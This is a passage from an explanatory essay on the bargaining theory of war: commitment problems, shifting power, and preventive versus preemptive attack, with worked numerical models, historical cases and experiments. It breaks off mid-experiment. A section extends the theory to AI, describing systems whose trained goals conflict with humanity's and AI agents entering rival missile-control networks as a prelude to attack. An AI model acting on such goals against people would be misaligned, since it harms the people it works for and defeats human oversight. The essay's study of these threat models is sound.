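# Shifting Power, Preventive Attack and Commitment Problems among States and AI Systems

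## Bargaining, war and promises that cannot be enforced

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer some agreement to fighting, but at least one side would later gain by breaking the agreement and nothing prevents it from doing so. Political scientists developed the idea mainly to explain wars between states, particularly why a state that expects to fall behind a rival might attack while it is still strong. More recently, researchers have applied the same reasoning to governments racing to build powerful AI, and to AI systems that might one day be parties to a conflict.

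The idea belongs to a larger body of work that treats war as failed bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that this view has displaced an older one in widely used textbooks (they cite one, which Lake co-wrote). The older view explained a war by what the attacker wanted, such as land, status or an empire. But such motives are far more common than wars. Most pairs of states never fight each other, including some with serious quarrels, so a motive can't be the whole explanation.

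### The puzzle of costly war

The political scientist James Fearon gave the bargaining view its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why wars keep happening when both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy lives and wealth. They could avoid those losses by agreeing at the start to whatever settlement the war would eventually produce.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. If they fight, A has a 70 per cent chance of taking all of it, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 60 to A (70 per cent of 100, less 10) and 20 to B (30 per cent of 100, less 10). A should accept any peaceful share above 60. B should accept any deal that leaves it more than 20, so any deal that gives A less than 80. Both therefore do better than war under any division that gives A between 60 and 80.

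This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs. In Fearon's general version, A wins with probability p and the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where c_A and c_B are the costs of war relative to the value of the stake. If A's chance of winning were 90 per cent instead of 70, the range would run from 80 to 100, which is just as wide but worse for B. Relative strength therefore determines who gets the better deal, but by itself it gives no reason for war, so the weak side should expect to concede a lot without a fight.

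The result needs only three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to getting half for certain. And the stake must be divisible finely enough for some split to fall inside the range.

### Why bargaining can still fail

Fearon's first explanation for why rational leaders might still fight is private information. Suppose B thinks its chance of winning is 55 per cent, while A still thinks B's chance is 30 per cent. B now holds out for 45 and A for 60, so no division of 100 satisfies both.

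That explanation is incomplete, because A and B could share what each knows about its own army and find the range again. But each also wants a good deal, and so has a reason to exaggerate. If a show of firmness won concessions, everyone would put one on, so nobody learns much from it. Sometimes a side instead has a reason to hide its strength. In February 1904 Japan's chief of staff put the odds of beating Russia at about even, provided Japan attacked at once, while Russian leaders were close to certain that they would win. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan. Explaining the plan to the Russians might have got Japan a better offer, but it would also have made the plan less likely to work.

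Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation. Even when a prize can't be divided, as with a throne, states can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere, and in principle they could take turns or draw lots. The political scientist Robert Powell goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), pointing out that war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and a destructive one. In the example above, A and B could hold a draw that gives A the whole prize 70 times in 100. The draw is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, against 60 and 20 from fighting. The difficulty is that the loser of the draw still has an army and no particular reason to accept the result. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He concludes that there are two basic explanations for war,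 private information and the inability to commit. This seems logically right, although it leaves open how often leaders would refuse to gamble on a holy site or a capital city.

Powell also argues that explanations of war have focused too much on private information, partly because some wars last so long. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. After a few years of fighting, each side has a fairly good idea of what the other can do, so private information is a poor explanation for why such long wars continue.

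Powell also cites the approach of war in 1939. British leaders became more willing to fight as they became surer of what Hitler wanted, whereas they should have become less willing if uncertainty were the cause. This case is weaker evidence than the civil wars because it rests on a judgement that Britain and Germany would have fought even with full knowledge of each other. Powell concedes that the evidence before the summer of 1940 is also consistent with Hitler gambling that Britain would back down. Most wars probably involve both uncertainty and commitment problems.

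### What makes a promise credible

A promise is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, the economic historian Douglass North draws on the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle to distinguish two ways this can happen. The promiser may still want to keep the promise when the time comes, or may be unable to do anything else. Ulysses is the usual example of the second, because he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

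North's example is an absolute ruler who promises to let his subjects keep part of what they produce. If they believe him, they work harder and everyone gets richer, including the ruler. But once the wealth exists, he can seize it. He might arrange matters so that he expects to collect more over many years by keeping his promise than he could seize in one. Or he might give real power to his subjects' representatives, so that seizing the wealth is no longer his decision. The first arrangement is fragile, because a war that empties the treasury makes him value immediate revenue over future revenue, and confiscation becomes attractive again.

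Within a country, courts enforce many promises. If a supplier takes the money and keeps the goods, the customer can sue. States have no equivalent authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Jackson and Morelli (2009) note in *The Reasons for Wars* that a body such as the United Nations can sometimes act as an enforcer, but enforcement then depends on whether its members are willing to act. An agreement between states generally has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Reputation can help, because a state with many treaties may keep one it dislikes so that other states continue to trust it.

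Fearon argues that anarchy, the lack of an enforcer, leads to war only where someone would gain by breaking the deal. Suppose A and B, from the earlier example, settle on 70 for A and 30 for B, and their relative strength never changes. Attacking would get A only 60 and B only 20, so neither has a reason to attack. The agreement holds without anyone to enforce it, even if they dislike each other intensely.

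Now let A's chance of winning rise from 70 to 90 per cent. This is a power shift, a change over time in what each side could secure by fighting. A could now get 80 from a war, so a promise to stay at 70 is a promise to give up at least 10 for nothing. A would want to reopen the deal, and B, facing a war worth nothing to it, would have to give way. B can work all this out in advance. A's sincerity today doesn't help much, because the incentive to demand more will arrive along with the strength. And B need not suspect A of any special greed. In Fearon's model each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and the promise still fails. (Not every power shift is enough to cause a war. Powell derived a condition for how large and fast it must be.)

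Fearon describes two other circumstances that can have the same effect. One is a large advantage to whoever strikes first. The other is a dispute over something that is a source of strength, so conceding it weakens a side in every later negotiation. In 1939, for example, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands were worth much less than a war, but the Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use his improved position to press for more. The Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to bind himself may have contributed, and he finds that private information also caused trouble in the negotiations.

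### States, companies and AI systems

The reasoning applies to any parties that want things, can foresee each other's choices and can hurt each other. States are the original case. Companies bargain too, but courts can usually enforce their agreements, so many promises that would be worthless between states are credible between firms. That protection weakens when a company deals with a government that no court can easily compel.

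AI systems can play two different roles here. In one, a system acts for someone, as a lawyer or a diplomat does. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) uses "bargaining" broadly enough to cover algorithmic trading, litigation and diplomacy between national AI projects. In these cases, the people or institutions behind the systems gain or lose from the outcome, although the systems may be able to make kinds of commitment that people can't.

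In the other role, an AI system has aims of its own that conflict with people's. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), thinks this could happen because a system's goals emerge from training instead of being written directly by developers, and may differ from what the developers intended. His AI party could be a single agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation or government made up of different systems. He restricts the argument to systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict would hardly apply to something vastly stronger, much as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. The bargaining range supports this restriction, because a party that is certain to win at no cost to itself would hold out for the entire 100.

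Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive task. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* connects these ideas to Fearon's argument. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would then gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country with that advantage could break any earlier treaty, and nobody could punish it. The estimate is one person's judgement rather than the result of a calculation, but the connection to Fearon's argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

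### What the model leaves out

So far A and B have each been a single decision-maker that calculates correctly. Fearon makes this assumption explicitly and says that what it excludes is very important in practice. The most obvious omission is that the people who order wars rarely suffer the losses.

Now suppose that A's leader bears none of the war's costs and expects, on top of the 100, a personal prize of glory worth 20 if A wins. War is now worth 84 to the leader (70 per cent of 120), but B will concede at most 80. No bargaining range remains, even though each country as a whole would still be better off with peace. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli find that when a leader's balance of risk and reward differs enough from the country's, no payment from one country to the other can prevent war, even if both could enforce a peace treaty. Powell describes a related case in which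 the faction in power fights because victory would help it stay there. The rival faction would prefer to buy it off but cannot credibly promise to share power later.

Bargaining among more than two parties creates another problem. Suppose three countries are equally strong, and any two could defeat the third with few losses. Jackson and Morelli observe that whatever division the countries propose, some pair would do better by joining forces against the third and splitting its share. A single country can also behave like several if its factions want different things, and outsiders may then not know what offer would satisfy it.

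Leaders may not calculate in this way at all. If they did, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them think the rival is stronger than they had thought. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of a leader drawing that inference in a crisis, though leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. This is a problem for the private-information explanation in particular.

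The AI versions have the same gaps, and sometimes larger ones. DiGiovanni's model has two agents with no private information, and it leaves out the choices of the human developers who shape them. Goldstein argues that the internal structure of the parties matters less than the game they are playing. That may hold for identical copies that always agree, but it is harder to accept for "humanity", which has never bargained as one party and whose governments and companies would each be tempted to make a separate deal.

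## Preventive and preemptive attack: two reasons to strike first

A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later. If A's chance of winning a war against B is about to rise from 70 to 90 per cent, B has a reason to attack even if A plans to attack nobody. A preemptive attack is one made because the attacker thinks the other side is about to attack and that striking first is an advantage. Even when the balance of power is steady, B may attack for this reason if it sees A fuelling its bombers and thinks they will take off that night.

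### What each attacker fears

The political scientist Jack Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as a strategy in which a state uses military force to keep relative military power from shifting against it. He sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". Such a state cares less about the current dispute than about its rival's future strength, and it wants a war now because it expects to face a worse one, or a worse bargaining position, in a few years. A preemptive attacker doesn't want a war, but believes that one is hours or days away and would rather strike first. Levy notes that a state with a preventive motive may try to provoke its rival into starting the war, so that the rival takes the blame. Doing so would defeat the purpose of a preemptive attack, which is to strike before the rival does.

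Some definitions assume that a preventive attacker is sure of a later war. The US Defense Department's definition, as quoted in Lindley (2006), *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, requires a belief that conflict is inevitable though not imminent, and that delay would be riskier. Fearon shows that B needs no such belief, because even if A never attacks, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought that Iraq would invade the United States, even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given Iraq a great deal of bargaining power.

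The most common objection to preventive war is that leaders can hardly ever know that a war is inevitable. Betts (2003) makes this objection in *Striking First*, adds that many conflicts cool with time, and concludes that preventive war is almost always a bad choice. In Fearon's version of preventive war, leaders don't have to predict a war, so the objection is somewhat weaker. They still have to predict that the rival will keep growing stronger and will use its strength against them, and they could easily be wrong about either.

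The two motives also go away for different reasons. If B learns that A's bombers were only on exercise, the preemptive motive disappears, but the preventive motive remains because A is still growing stronger. For the preventive motive to fade, B must expect the shift to stop or reverse, or find a way to offset it, such as the new allies, additional weapons or economic revival that Levy mentions. Otherwise A has to find a way to bind itself, which brings back the commitment problem.

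### Two gunslingers and no sheriff

Fearon explains preemptive attack with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather they agree to leave each other alone than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce this bargain, neither can rely on it, because each knows the other would shoot him in the back if he got the chance. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain a bargain by punishing anyone who breaks it, but a gunslinger who is shot may not survive to punish the other.

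States face the same problem when attacking first greatly improves the odds of winning. Take A and B again, with a stake of 100 and war costs of 10 each, and suppose that A wins 70 per cent of the time if both attack at once. Now let A's chance be 75 per cent if A strikes first and 65 per cent if B does. A could get 65 by striking first (75 less 10), so it won't accept less than that in peace. B could get 25 by striking first (35 less 10), so it won't let A have more than 75. The range of workable deals has shrunk from 20 to 10. Larger advantages shrink it further:

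| A's chance of winning if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 75% | 65% | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 85% | 55% | 75 | 65 | No workable deal |

With the odds in the bottom row, suppose A and B agree on 70 for A and 30 for B. A could get 75 by striking first and B could get 35, so each gains 5 by breaking the agreement. If both attack at the same time, A gets 60 and B gets 20, which is worse for both than keeping the agreement. But a side that holds back while the other attacks does even worse, getting 45 if it is A and 5 if it is B. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In general, no agreement is self-enforcing when A's chance of winning if it strikes first exceeds its chance if it strikes second by more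 than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Other advantages of attacking have different effects. If a state merely loses fewer lives and resources by attacking than by defending, the bargaining range narrows, but Fearon finds that no commitment problem follows. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, the range can widen, because states that care most about survival fear war more.

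Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often eliminated the range of deals that would hold. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none who reasoned that one side would attack whatever they agreed. They had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war more dangerous, because the sides are more likely to miss a deal through a bluff or a misjudgement if only a few deals would hold.

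In a milder version of the problem, neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. Fearon thinks that two governments could easily resolve this by talking, since each only needs reassurance. That seems too optimistic, because a government planning a surprise attack would also offer reassurance, and Betts says that Cold War strategists worried chiefly about conditions that could lead a state to preempt by mistake.

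### Waiting as a loss of power

Powell argues that preventive and preemptive attacks come from a single mechanism. With the odds in the bottom row of the table, A has an 85 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now. If it makes an offer instead, B gets the opportunity to attack first, and A's chance drops to 55 per cent. A has lost 30 percentage points just by talking. That is a power shift like the one that worried B earlier, except that it takes a single move rather than years, and it is larger than the 20 that peace would save. (Powell's general condition covers both cases.)

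This account of the model is convincing, and it explains why the same anarchy produces both kinds of attack. The distinction is still useful, because the two shifts have different sources. Suppose A and B move their missiles into submarines and deep silos, where a surprise attack would destroy few of them. A's chance of winning is now 70 per cent whoever attacks first, the range is back to 20, and the preemptive motive is gone. But if A's economy is still on course to raise that chance to 90 per cent, B has as much reason as before to attack this year.

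Hardening an arsenal can sometimes weaken the preventive motive as well. If B's missiles could survive anything A is likely to build, and could still devastate A, then B may have little to fear from A's growth. But hardening can also strengthen the preventive motive while the work is under way. If A's missiles are exposed today but will be safe next year, B has a new preventive reason to strike before then.

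Both motives may be present in one crisis. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera expects them to grow together when attacking is easier than defending. In his view, first-strike advantages are then larger, which raises the danger of preemptive war, and windows of opportunity are also larger, which raises the danger of preventive war.

### How rare preemptive war has been

Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) gives the standard count of preemptive wars. Betts reports that Reiter found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War, and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war.

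Even a count of three preemptive wars may be too high. Levy uses Germany in 1914 as an example of a preventive motive. China entered the Korean War fearing that American forces would attack it once they reached the Yalu River, on its border, but Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. China's attack still counts as preemptive if the test is what the attacker believed, though the American attack it feared was probably not coming.

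Betts argues that preemptive attacks are rare because a government can seldom tell whether a mobilising rival is preparing to attack or taking precautions out of fear of being attacked itself. Striking first also has political disadvantages, which Fearon says concerned leaders until the end of the July 1914 crisis.

Preventive wars seem to be more common than preemptive ones, though how much more common depends heavily on who does the count. According to Betts, most governments that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively, so anyone who accepts their reasons will find many cases. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy, however, can think of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself, and he prefers to treat it as one cause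 among several.

Lindley used databases of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 to estimate how many were preemptive or preventive. His estimates range from 19 to 33 per cent, and his best figure is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The databases don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he couldn't separate the two kinds. If Reiter's count is roughly right, most of the 23 must have been preventive, although the two counts cover different periods and use different criteria.

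Lindley's method is also indirect. He put a war in this category mainly when a state content with the existing order attacked one seeking to change it. This excludes wars started by states that wanted to expand but also feared decline, and it may include some wars that don't belong. The attackers he identified had less than half the power of their targets, but Levy says weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones. Lindley takes the imbalance as a sign of desperation, which is possible. Still, his figure is better evidence that defensive reasons for striking first are fairly common than it is of how common each reason is.

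### The 1967 war

On 5 June 1967, after three weeks of tension, Israel's air force attacked air bases in Egypt, Syria and Jordan and destroyed about 80 per cent of those countries' warplanes on the ground. Betts considers this the one real case in which preemption was clearly right. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran and the political rhetoric was hostile. He thinks this was about as good as circumstantial evidence of a coming attack ever gets. Egypt had also sent troops into the Sinai peninsula, usually put at about 80,000 but at 50,000 according to CIA documents.

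Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, disputes that Israel's attack in June 1967 was preemptive. He argues that a war is preemptive only if there is an acute crisis with both sides' forces on high alert, both sides have offensive weapons that an attack could destroy, and they are roughly equal in offensive strength. He concludes that the circumstances of June 1967 did not meet all three conditions. Israel's cabinet did record that the Arab armies were deploying for an attack that threatened the country's existence. But Kurtulus points out that governments have a reason to describe a surprise attack as defensive, and that outsiders rarely see how such decisions are made, so he gives more weight to material circumstances than to what ministers said.

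This disagreement is partly about the definition. Kurtulus would call an attack based on a false alarm an unintentional war, while the definition used here depends on what the attacker believed, whether or not it was true. His approach is easier to check but reveals little about motives, and a mistaken fear is as likely to start a war as an accurate one.

Israel's motives in 1967 were probably mixed. Betts also argues that Israel could not wait because it had to call up its reservists to match Arab numbers, and the economy risked collapse if they stayed away from work for long. He includes this in his case for preemption, but it is a preventive reason, since Israel would have been weaker within weeks even if no Arab army had moved.

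### The legal test of imminence

International lawyers trace the right to strike first to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British troops from Canada crossed into United States territory. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers have since taken this to require that the threatened attack be imminent and that the use of force be necessary and proportionate. A preemptive attack can meet these requirements, but a preventive one almost never can, because a state that fears what will happen in five years has time to try something else.

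Betts knows of no government that thought a war strategically necessary but held back because international law forbade it. Governments still have a reason to call a preventive war "preemption", because the legal difference makes that word more respectable. Betts accuses the Bush administration of doing this in 2003 to justify the Iraq war, which he considers preventive.

### Sabotage and the fear of a rival's AI

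Suppose a state's hackers corrupt a rival's AI system while it is still in training. The rival cannot yet use the system to attack anyone, so there is no attack to preempt, and the motive is preventive. This is true even if the system is a week from completion, because an imminent shift in power does not mean that an attack is imminent.

Levy would not call this preventive war. He reserves that term for the use of military force, and lists covert action as an alternative, along with building up arms and finding allies. "Preventive attack" can include sabotage that does serious damage, even if no war follows. Levy's questions about limited preventive strikes also apply to sabotage: how likely it is to work, how soon the target could rebuild, and whether the target would respond with force. If the developers can restore a backup in a few days, the sabotage delays them only that long and risks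 a much larger conflict.

The same distinction applies to a government deciding whether to use force against a rival's AI project. If B learns that A expects to have a system in a year that can break B's codes and find its submarines, bombing A's data centres now would be preventive. If B discovers that A's existing AI agents have entered the networks that control B's missiles and seem to be preparing to disable the missiles as the opening of an attack, a strike would be preemptive. If the agents had already begun to disable them, B would be responding to an attack under way. B could protect itself against these agents by disconnecting the networks or using a backup command system. Neither measure would help much against the future system, which may be able to defeat both. To protect itself against that system, B would need limits on A's project or some reason to trust how A would use it.

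A very capable system might go from completion to attack within hours, so B might claim that an attack was imminent even before the system was finished. That claim would be weak under Webster's test if B had known about the project for a year, because B would have had plenty of time to deliberate and try other means.

Writers on AI often call preventive attacks "pre-emptive". For example, the essay that applied Fearon's argument to superintelligence warns of "pre-emptive war" to stop an adversary from developing it, but the war it describes is motivated by fear of what the adversary could do once it had superintelligence. Anyone who took "pre-emptive" literally might expect better early warning and well-protected missiles to make such a war much less likely, but neither would stop the adversary from building the system.

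## How large and how fast a shift in power must be to cause war

A rival's growth can frighten a state without making an attack worthwhile. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently cost each of them 10 a year. As before, A's chance of winning is about to rise from 70 to 90 per cent. If B fights now, it can expect 20 a year (30 less 10). If B waits, A will be able to secure 80 a year by force (90 less 10), which leaves 20 a year that A could let B keep. B gains nothing by attacking as long as A lets it keep that 20.

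The shift in this example, 20 percentage points, equals the two sides' combined costs of war. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that bargaining is sure to break down if the shift in a single period is larger than those costs and both sides care enough about the future.

### The most a rising power can promise

Powell later restated the argument, measuring the losses from war as a share of the prize. The prize is worth 1 each year. The discount factor D is how much a side values next year's prize compared with this year's. If D is 0.9, next year's prize is worth 0.9 today, the one after that is worth 0.81, and the endless stream is worth 1/(1 − D), or 10. The winner of a war takes the stream minus a share c, which the fighting destroys. A wins with probability p if the two sides fight this year and q if they fight in any later year.

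If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − c)/(1 − D).

To prevent that, A can give B the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. A can also promise B a share of later prizes, but only up to a point. From next year A could get q(1 − c)/(1 − D) by fighting, so B would not believe a promise that left A with less than that. The most B can count on is the rest of the stream, discounted because it starts a year from now. A's best credible offer is therefore worth

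1 + D[1 − q(1 − c)]/(1 − D).

B fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − D and rearranging gives the condition for war:

Dq − p > c/(1 − c).

Suppose D = 0.9, c = 0.2, and A's chance of winning rises from p = 0.3 this year to 0.7 next year. The stream is worth 10, of which 8 would survive a war, so B can expect 70 per cent of 8, or 5.6, from fighting now. Next year A will be able to get 5.6 by fighting, which leaves at most 4.4 for B, worth 3.96 today. Even if A also gives B all of this year's prize, which is worth 1, B gets at most 4.96 from peace, so it attacks.

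Both sides would do better than war if B received 60 per cent of the prize every year. That arrangement would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, while war would be worth 5.6 to B and 2.4 to A. But next year A could get 5.6 by breaking its promise and only 4 by keeping it. With these values of D, c and p, war follows whenever q is above about 0.61.

If the war destroys 40 per cent of the prize instead of 20, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and q would have to exceed 1.07. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no shift from p = 0.3 is large enough to cause war. The table shows how high A's chance of winning next year would have to be for war to follow, starting from 30 per cent; war follows only if q exceeds the value shown.

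| Share of the prize that war destroys | D = 0.7 | D = 0.9 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 46% | 42% |
| 20% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| 30% | No shift is enough | 81% | 74% |
| 40% | No shift is enough | No shift is enough | 98% |
| 50% | No shift is enough | No shift is enough | No shift is enough |

Patience makes war more likely here, because a patient B cares more about the years in which it will be weak. If war would destroy half the prize or more, the condition for war fails whatever the starting point, the shift or the degree of patience. This result depends on some generous assumptions, but if they hold, it would seem to rule out preventive war between countries with large nuclear arsenals.

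### Who sets the terms after the shift

The most important of these assumptions is that A, once strong, will leave B everything that A could not take by force. This is reasonable if B makes the offers, because B can then offer A just enough to keep it from fighting. But in Fearon's model the rising side, A, makes the offers, so once A is strong it leaves B only as much as B could get by fighting and keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

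This changes the numbers a great deal. B can now expect only (1 − q)(1 − c)/(1 − D) from next year on, and the condition for war becomes

Dq − p > (1 − D)c/(1 − c).

With D = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p = 0.3, war now follows if q is above about 0.36, rather than 0.61. If war destroys 40 per cent of the prize, it follows if q is above about 0.41, whereas no shift was large enough under the earlier assumption. Real bargaining power presumably lies between these extremes, so the prospect of a very destructive war makes preventive attack less likely but doesn't rule it out.

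Powell finds the same sensitivity when a concession itself shifts power, as the Finns feared in 1939. He reviews a later model of Fearon's in which the state facing such demands never fights if each small concession shifts power only slightly. It keeps conceding because each new demand leaves it no worse off than fighting would. War requires a jump in power, which control of a mountain pass might bring. If the state making demands also sets the terms, any jump can be enough when both sides are patient. If its opponent sets them, the jump must be at least c/(1 − c), where c is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that is 25 percentage points. Powell doubts that control of many rivers or ridges would shift power that much.

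### Unequal losses, mistaken forecasts and lasting settlements

The condition also assumes that war destroys the same share whoever wins. Suppose instead that it destroys 40 per cent if A wins but only 10 per cent if B wins, perhaps because B expects to fight mostly on A's territory. With p = 0.3, D = 0.9 and B making the offers again, B can expect 6.3 from fighting this year, and war follows once q is above about 0.69. No shift is large enough to cause war when it destroys 40 per cent whoever wins. An average estimate of how destructive a war would be can therefore be misleading, because it matters a lot whether the declining side thinks it could avoid the worst of the destruction.

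Both sides must also agree about how far power will shift. Suppose war destroys 20 per cent whoever wins, and A's chance of winning will really be 50 per cent next year. A can then credibly offer B a deal worth 6.4, more than the 5.6 B expects from war. But if B believes A's chance will be 70 per cent, it values A's best offer at 4.96 and attacks. A may be unable to correct the mistake, because this is again a problem of private information.

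Another assumption is that A can't lock in future terms. In the original example, A's best offer fell short by 0.64 of one year's prize. If A could borrow that amount from someone else and pay it to B at once, there would be no war. A could also avoid war by handing over something that B would keep however strong A became. A and B might also bargain over the shift itself, with A agreeing to grow more slowly.

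By contrast, the winner of a war takes everything for ever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that an explanation based on shifting power is incomplete unless it specifies how fighting removes the cause of the war. This seems a serious problem for the theory. If B wins but A rebuilds within ten years, B has gained only a delay and faces the same choice again. The condition above best fits wars that would disarm or conquer the rising side, and it overstates the appeal of a limited strike.

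### Slow shifts that continue for years

In his 2004 paper, Powell doubted that ordinary economic growth could satisfy the condition. One country may grow faster than another for decades, but the military balance changes little in any one year. He thought these changes were too small to cause war in this way, though he admitted that choosing realistic values for such a simple model is extremely hard. A new weapon or AI system might shift power much faster, but its builder would have chosen that shift, whereas in Powell's model no one chooses it.

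The political scientist Colin Krainin showed in 2017 that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. B can look beyond next year. Over n years, the most A can do is give B the whole prize each year, and after that A must receive at least what its new strength would win. Going through the same steps as before, but with q now standing for A's chance of winning after n years, lasting peace is impossible if

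Dⁿq − p > c/(1 − c).

Suppose A's chance rises from 30 to 50 per cent next year and to 70 per cent the year after, with D = 0.9 and c = 0.2. Neither step is large enough to meet Powell's one-year condition, but B still attacks now. It can expect 5.6 from doing so. If it lets both steps happen without fighting, it can receive at most two full years' prizes and then whatever A can't take by force, which together are worth about 5.46 today. Waiting a year and then fighting would be worth even less.

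If the same rise takes three years, this condition no longer holds. But with D = 0.95 the rise can take four years and still cause war, and with D = 0.99 it can take 23 years, a rate of less than two percentage points a year. How slow a shift must be to avoid war therefore depends on how much the declining side cares about the distant future.

Few leaders can be patient enough for the 23-year case. Levy and the political scientist Norrin Ripsman, quoted in Tingley's paper, say that leaders, particularly democratic ones, tend to have short time horizons, which weakens their incentive to use force against future threats. The calculation also assumes that B can forecast the balance of power two decades ahead and that the results of a war would last at least that long. Krainin's result implies that economic growth could cause preventive war, but it may rarely be enough to do so.

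### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell describes another way states can end up fighting, which doesn't require a shift in power. So far, A and B's armies have cost them nothing. In reality, each state must spend money every year to deter the other, and the winner of a war could stop spending it.

Suppose A and B each spend 8 per cent of their combined resources on arms every year, and a war would permanently destroy 12 per cent of those resources. Peace leaves the two sides 84 per cent to live on, while the winner of a war would have 88 per cent because it would no longer need to arm. If both sides are patient, at least one of them prefers to fight, even if neither would gain anything by attacking first. In general, at least one side prefers war when the share of resources it would destroy is smaller than the two arms budgets combined. If attackers have an advantage, less arms spending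 is enough to cause war, because each side also loses something by staying on the defensive.

President Eisenhower considered this reasoning in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He thought the United States would have to stay ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could expect to suffer itself. If the cost of staying ready continued indefinitely, he wrote, it might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". Powell infers that Eisenhower expected deterrence to work but feared it would be too expensive.

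The United States never started that war, so the letter is evidence only that a president took the argument seriously. He also had an ordinary preventive motive, because the Soviet nuclear force was growing. A winner can stop arming only if it has no other rivals. Mutual disarmament would save A and B more than a war would, but each would need to be confident that the other had disarmed.

### Laboratory tests

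Historians can rarely measure how much a leader cared about the future, but an experimenter can control how long a game is likely to last. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) paired students anonymously to play a version of Fearon's game. In each period one student, A, proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and the other, B, accepted or rejected the offer. Rejection meant war, in which both paid 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent from then on.

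Two groups of 36 students played games with different chances of continuing after each period, 30 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other. This probability has the same effect as D. When it is 0.3, A should offer 0.73 in the first period and B should accept. When it is 0.7, B should reject any offer, even the entire prize. Students played everyone else in their session, then played them all again, and earned a dollar a point.

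In the first round of games, Tingley found almost no difference between the groups. In the second, B rejected 63 per cent of opening offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it wasn't, a difference that could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.08). But many students in the short-future group had made offers so low that B had good reason to refuse them. Among second-round offers of 0.7 or more, B rejected 61 per cent when the game was likely to continue and 35 per cent when it wasn't, a difference much harder to put down to chance.

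The students' choices therefore changed in the direction that Fearon's model predicts, but the rates were far from the predicted 100 per cent and zero. The experiment also had no group in which power stayed the same. A longer future made the prize for winning a war larger while the cost stayed at 0.2, so some students may have fought simply because war had become a better gamble.

*War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) varied the future differently, by making economic prospects decline, stay constant or improve. Players knew which condition they were in when they chose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival. Conflict was most common when prospects were declining and least common when they were improving. This counts against reading Tingley's result to mean that a more valuable future generally leads to more fighting, though the games differ too much for one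 result to refute the other. A promising future probably makes people more careful and also gives a declining side more to lose by waiting.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, directly tested how the size of the shift affects the decision to fight. In their main experiment, 230 students in Nanjing played a two-stage game. The rising player, A, offered B part of 10 tokens in the first stage and part of another 10 in the second. B could accept or fight. A fight at either stage cancelled all the offers, cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner 20.

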